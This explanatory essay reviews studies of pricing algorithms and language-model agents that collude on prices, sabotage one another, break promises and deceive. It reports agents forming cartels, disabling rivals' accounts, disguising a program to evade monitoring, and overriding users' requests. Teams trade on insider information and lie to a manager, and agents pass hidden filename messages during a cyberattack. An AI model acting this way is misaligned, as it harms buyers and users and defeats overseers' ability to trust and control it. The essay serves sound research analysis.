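Buyers depend on competition between sellers to keep prices down, so they pay more if the sellers' agents learn to cooperate. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple market. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 0.10 a unit. Every round, buyers purchase 1,000 units from the cheaper seller, or 500 from each if the prices are equal, but they never pay more than 0.36 a unit. Prices move in steps of 0.013. The table shows each side's gain in one round. The buyers' gain is what they save compared with paying 0.36 a unit.

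| Prices | Seller A | Seller B | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers charge 0.36 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| A cuts its price to 0.347 | 247 | 0 | 13 |
| Both sellers charge 0.113 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 247 |

If both sellers charge 0.36, either can nearly double its profit by cutting its price one step. Each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price reaches 0.113, where neither can gain by changing its price alone. The sellers face a social dilemma in which keeping prices high is the cooperative choice, so a training method that reliably taught competing sellers to cooperate would teach them to form cartels. Whatever the sellers gain by cooperating comes from the buyers, because the gains in every row add up to 260.

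### Learning to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market for two similar products. Each program keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for every price *a* it could charge after every pair of prices *s* in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and each entry estimates the discounted profit that will follow. After a round, the program adjusts the entry it has just used:

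$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here *r* is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new pair of prices, and α sets the weight of the new experience. Each program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimates. The programs had no prior knowledge of the market and could not send each other messages.

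Calvano and colleagues compared the average profit π with two benchmarks, the profit $\pi^N$ in the competitive equilibrium and the profit $\pi^M$ that the sellers would earn if they set prices together as a monopolist:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Δ ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with 1,000 simulated markets for each. It was 85% in the combination studied most closely. The programs kept prices high through punishment, which also supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A price cut led to a limited period of low prices, and then both programs gradually returned to the earlier level.

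High prices alone would not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that a price cut would raise their profits. Calvano and colleagues therefore calculated each program's best response to the other's final policy. In about half of the markets, both programs were playing their best responses, and on average a program gave up only about 0.2% of its possible return.

These programs are naive learners, which usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The long random phase probably explains much of the difference. During that phase, each program could try every price in every situation about 20 times, so it could find a profitable arrangement that it might never have reached by small steps from its starting point.

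The programs' cooperation depended on how much they valued future profit. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor γ to 0.35, Δ fell from over 80% to 16%, and the rounding of prices alone could account for about 12%. At still lower values of γ, Δ rose slightly, which they attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. A program that gave substantial weight to its rival's profit would have kept prices high even if it placed no value on future profit. Neither program's reward included the rival's profit or the buyers' savings. The rival did well because it could answer a price cut with one of its own, while the buyers, represented by a demand formula, could only buy less.

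Cooperation weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial. The main reservation is that, with typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, although they began raising prices much earlier.

### Petrol stations in Germany

A real seller would lose money while its program experimented for that long, so evidence from an actual market is especially valuable. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations. Germany's price-disclosure policy lets both researchers and pricing software follow the stations' prices.

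Such software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain in a summary with the same title how they inferred adoption:

1. They tracked four signs of automated pricing at each station: how often its price changed in a day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather.
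2. For each sign, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply.
3. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two signs changed within four weeks of each other.

About a fifth of the stations met this standard, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

Stations that adopt the software may also differ from others in ways that affect their margins. Assad and colleagues therefore based their estimates on how widely each brand's stations had adopted it, which they took as a sign of whether headquarters supported it. This works only if headquarters affected margins through the software alone. A brand that changed its pricing strategy in the same summer would distort the result.

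Adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, in which case they rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. This pattern suggests that adoption weakened competition, because better demand forecasts would also have helped stations without competitors. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier working paper on the same market, Assad estimated increases of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted.

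The stations' reactions to each other are harder to interpret. Where all local stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This could be punishment, but a competitive station would also match a cut to keep its customers. Calvano and colleagues mention that prices could also stay high by mistake, because software that ignores rivals can underestimate how many customers a higher price drives away. The quick reactions to price cuts count against that explanation here.

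Outsiders also don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If they did, they might have coordinated through their supplier, without any program having to learn to cooperate with a rival. More than 20 American lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords, of helping its customers coordinate in this way. Clark and Ershov point out that most countries' competition laws do not forbid software from raising prices without any agreement between companies.

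### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without practice rounds. Bichler and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the market with a cost of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.36. The model's parameters stayed fixed, and it adapted only through the records and notes in its prompt.

In one version, the model chose a price every round after reading up to 100 rounds of past results, including its rival's prices. Two such agents left buyers with only 15% of the 260 available, which corresponds to an average price of about 0.32. In another version, the model saw only a summary of its own results and set the probability of each price every 25 or 50 rounds. Two of those agents left buyers with 95%, at an average price of about 0.11.

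The versions differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a second market with differentiated products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the increase over the competitive price. Each result comes from only five runs, which varied widely. But the information given to the agents seems to have mattered more than their instructions, since agents in the 50-round version still priced competitively with the profit-oriented prompt.

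The model's notes fit this explanation. When it could see its rival's prices, it often wrote about avoiding price wars, and it sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because the rival might respond by lowering its own. Bichler and colleagues caution that such notes may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Agents that hold prices up together may still exploit each other. In a single run of 300 rounds, one agent charged the ceiling price throughout the last 100. Over those 100 rounds, the other matched it two thirds of the time and undercut it by one step the rest of the time, which gave it 66% of the profit. The first agent earned about 87 a round, compared with the 130 it would have earned under full cooperation. Buyers gained almost nothing from the undercutting, because the average price was still 0.356.

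Most of the ordinary learning methods that Bichler and colleagues tested ended near the competitive price. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, did so in five of its seven pairings. The tendency that leaves two naive learners worse off in the prisoner's dilemma benefits buyers here. Calvano and colleagues' result therefore does not hold for all learning programs, and Bichler and colleagues note that later work found that it depends on the market and on how the programs explore.

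### Claude agents in collusion and conflict

Neither Bichler and colleagues nor the researchers behind the other recent studies of collusion and conflict between language-model agents trained their models against one another. Their results are a baseline for how current models behave together without added joint training of the kind described in earlier sections.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a pricing game with three to eight Claude agents. Each had the same costs and aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". Without a channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic does not give the number of runs or the rate of collusion,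 so we know that these agents can collude but not how often they do.

A second experiment set the agents in conflict. Three copies of the same model each had to convert a program on a shared machine to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each of several Claude models. Agents of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. One agent planned to make its Rust program report itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

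With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The truces don't clearly show goodwill, because Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace. In several runs they settled the dispute with a speed contest between the languages, and in one of these the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then accepted the result and gave up their own tasks.

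Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In one software project, 18 of 30 Claude agents independently chose the same name for a branch of the code, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk, they all defected at the same time. Sellers that run on the same model might therefore arrive at matching prices partly because they reason alike. A pricing game between models from different companies would help separate the effect of similar reasoning from responses to a rival's behaviour.

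### Agents that work for different people

In many real settings, agents have different users but no instruction to compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios involved researchers who shared a computing budget, programmers who shared a release deadline, patients who needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups that placed a joint order or booking. The table shows results for two Claude models when the team's agents could exchange messages.

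| Setting and measure | Opus 5: team, coordinator | Sonnet 5: team, coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 30%, 64% | 12%, 32% |
| Release deadline, share of best possible value | 81%, 92% | 78%, 93% |
| Clinic, urgent and displaced patients both booked | 70.5%, 84.3% | 65.3%, 74.2% |

The measure for joint orders and bookings was whether the outcome respected one user's explicit request. Coordinators achieved this about twice as often as teams did.

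In the computing scenarios, teams of GPT or Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 teams averaged 0.59 times, and Opus 5 teams never did it. Runs with this interference usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without it. Behaviour that looks ruthless may therefore serve the group, as when an agent stops a stranger's unimportant job to make room for an urgent one, even though it should have asked.

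In the joint orders, at least one agent overrode the user's request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. Agents also made unsupported claims about a person in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. Opus 5 itself judged these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

Much of the trouble arose because an agent could complete an order before another agent's message had reached it. Someone had sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but the agent that placed the order had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The outcome then met the request in 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% when they repeated the runs unchanged. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from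 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. These agents were able to serve the group, so their earlier failures are weak evidence of indifference to other users. Paliskara and colleagues nevertheless recommend research on training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users.

### Promises that the experimenter assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a clearer choice between their own payoff and the group's. They tested nine models in six one-round games with three to five players. In the prompt, they told the model which actions it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual decision.

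On average, the models broke the announced promise in 56.6% of cases, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a small model, to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke promises 72.9% of the time when doing so could benefit them without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it could benefit them at the group's expense.

One of the games may help explain these averages. Each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. In a group of three, a player who contributes one token loses half a token overall and gives each of the others half a token. GPT-5 and two other models broke their promises in 83% of cases in this game. A model that always contributed nothing would break promises at the same rate, because one promise in six was to contribute nothing. These models may therefore have chosen the most profitable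 action without considering the promise. This would fit Shi and colleagues' finding that most models' explanations showed little awareness of breaking a promise. Qwen3-30B kept every promise in the same game, but it may only have repeated the number in its prompt.

The models did not choose these promises and were instructed to maximise their own payout, so the experiment measures how much an assigned promise restrains a model under that instruction. Untrained bargaining models also misled the other side about their price limits, so models can mislead without having been assigned a promise.

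### One trader or a team of three

Agents can also cooperate in deceiving the person they work for. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, placed models in a simulated investment firm that had received secret information about a merger. Trading on it would be illegal insider trading. In the single-agent version, one agent decided whether to trade and reported to a manager, who asked directly whether it had known about the merger beforehand. In the team version, one agent passed on information, another recommended a strategy, and a third decided and reported. Onyame and colleagues ran seven openly available models 14,000 times in each version, under four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure.

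| Outcome | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the secret information | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Gave a deceptive report, among runs with such a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept deceiving when questioned, among runs with a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Traded, deceived and kept deceiving, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The share of all runs with persistent deception doubled almost entirely because teams traded more often than single agents. Single agents that made the trade lied about it nearly as readily as teams did. Working in a team therefore made agents much more willing to make the trade but, at least by these measures, only slightly more willing to cover it up.

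Besides cooperation, the team version also gave the deciding agent a colleague's analysis and recommendation, which the single agent did not have. Giving the single agent a scripted recommendation to trade would show how much of the increase comes from this advice. Onyame and colleagues found shared cover stories in the conversations, which suggests that the agents did more than follow advice, but they do not show how much the stories contributed.

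The instructions and the pressure also affected the results. Under what Onyame and colleagues call existential pressure, teams traded on the information in 95.6% of runs and single agents in 41.5%. The gap between teams and single agents in persistent deception was 71 percentage points under ethical instructions but 19 points under ruthless ones, because single agents given ruthless instructions already deceived often.

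### Other causes, and what companies have disclosed

The price fixing, sabotage and broken promises resemble what multi-agent training has produced in experiments, but models can behave in these ways without it. One likely cause is their instructions, since the sellers were told to pursue profit, the programmers were given incompatible tasks, and the models with assigned promises were told to maximise their payout. Another is human writing, which contains many accounts of cartels, office rivalries and insider trading. A model that proposes minimum prices within three rounds, with its parameters fixed, must have learned the idea earlier.

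Training a single agent with reinforcement learning could have similar effects. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to override whatever gets in its way, including another agent's work. In the study of insider trading, Onyame and colleagues trained each model separately on general examples of honesty, none about insider trading, and then trained it further with guidance from a small model that had received the same honesty training. Persistent deception by teams fell from 62% of runs to 15%. Since training models individually can reduce deception in a team, other individual training could plausibly increase it.

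Public information about how companies train these agents does not show whether they learned to cooperate at outsiders' expense by training together. Anthropic's report describes models that worked together in experiments, but it does not state whether they had trained together. It lists environments that put social pressure on agents as future work. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI researchers said in August 2026 that their agents had coordinated through unintended channels during a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent set up a hidden message board using filenames, and another reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. The incident shows agents cooperating at an outsider's expense outside a planned experiment, but it does not show that they learned to do so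 by training together.

A developer could separate these causes by training two copies of the same model. One would train only on individual tasks, and the other would train for just as long with co-players, each rewarded for its own score. Both would then play the same pricing game under the same instructions. If only the jointly trained copy fixed prices, joint training would be the likely cause. The developer could also tell the sellers that high prices now cause the buyers much greater hardship, while keeping the buyers' purchases the same. A seller that gave the buyers' interests any substantial weight would lower its price.
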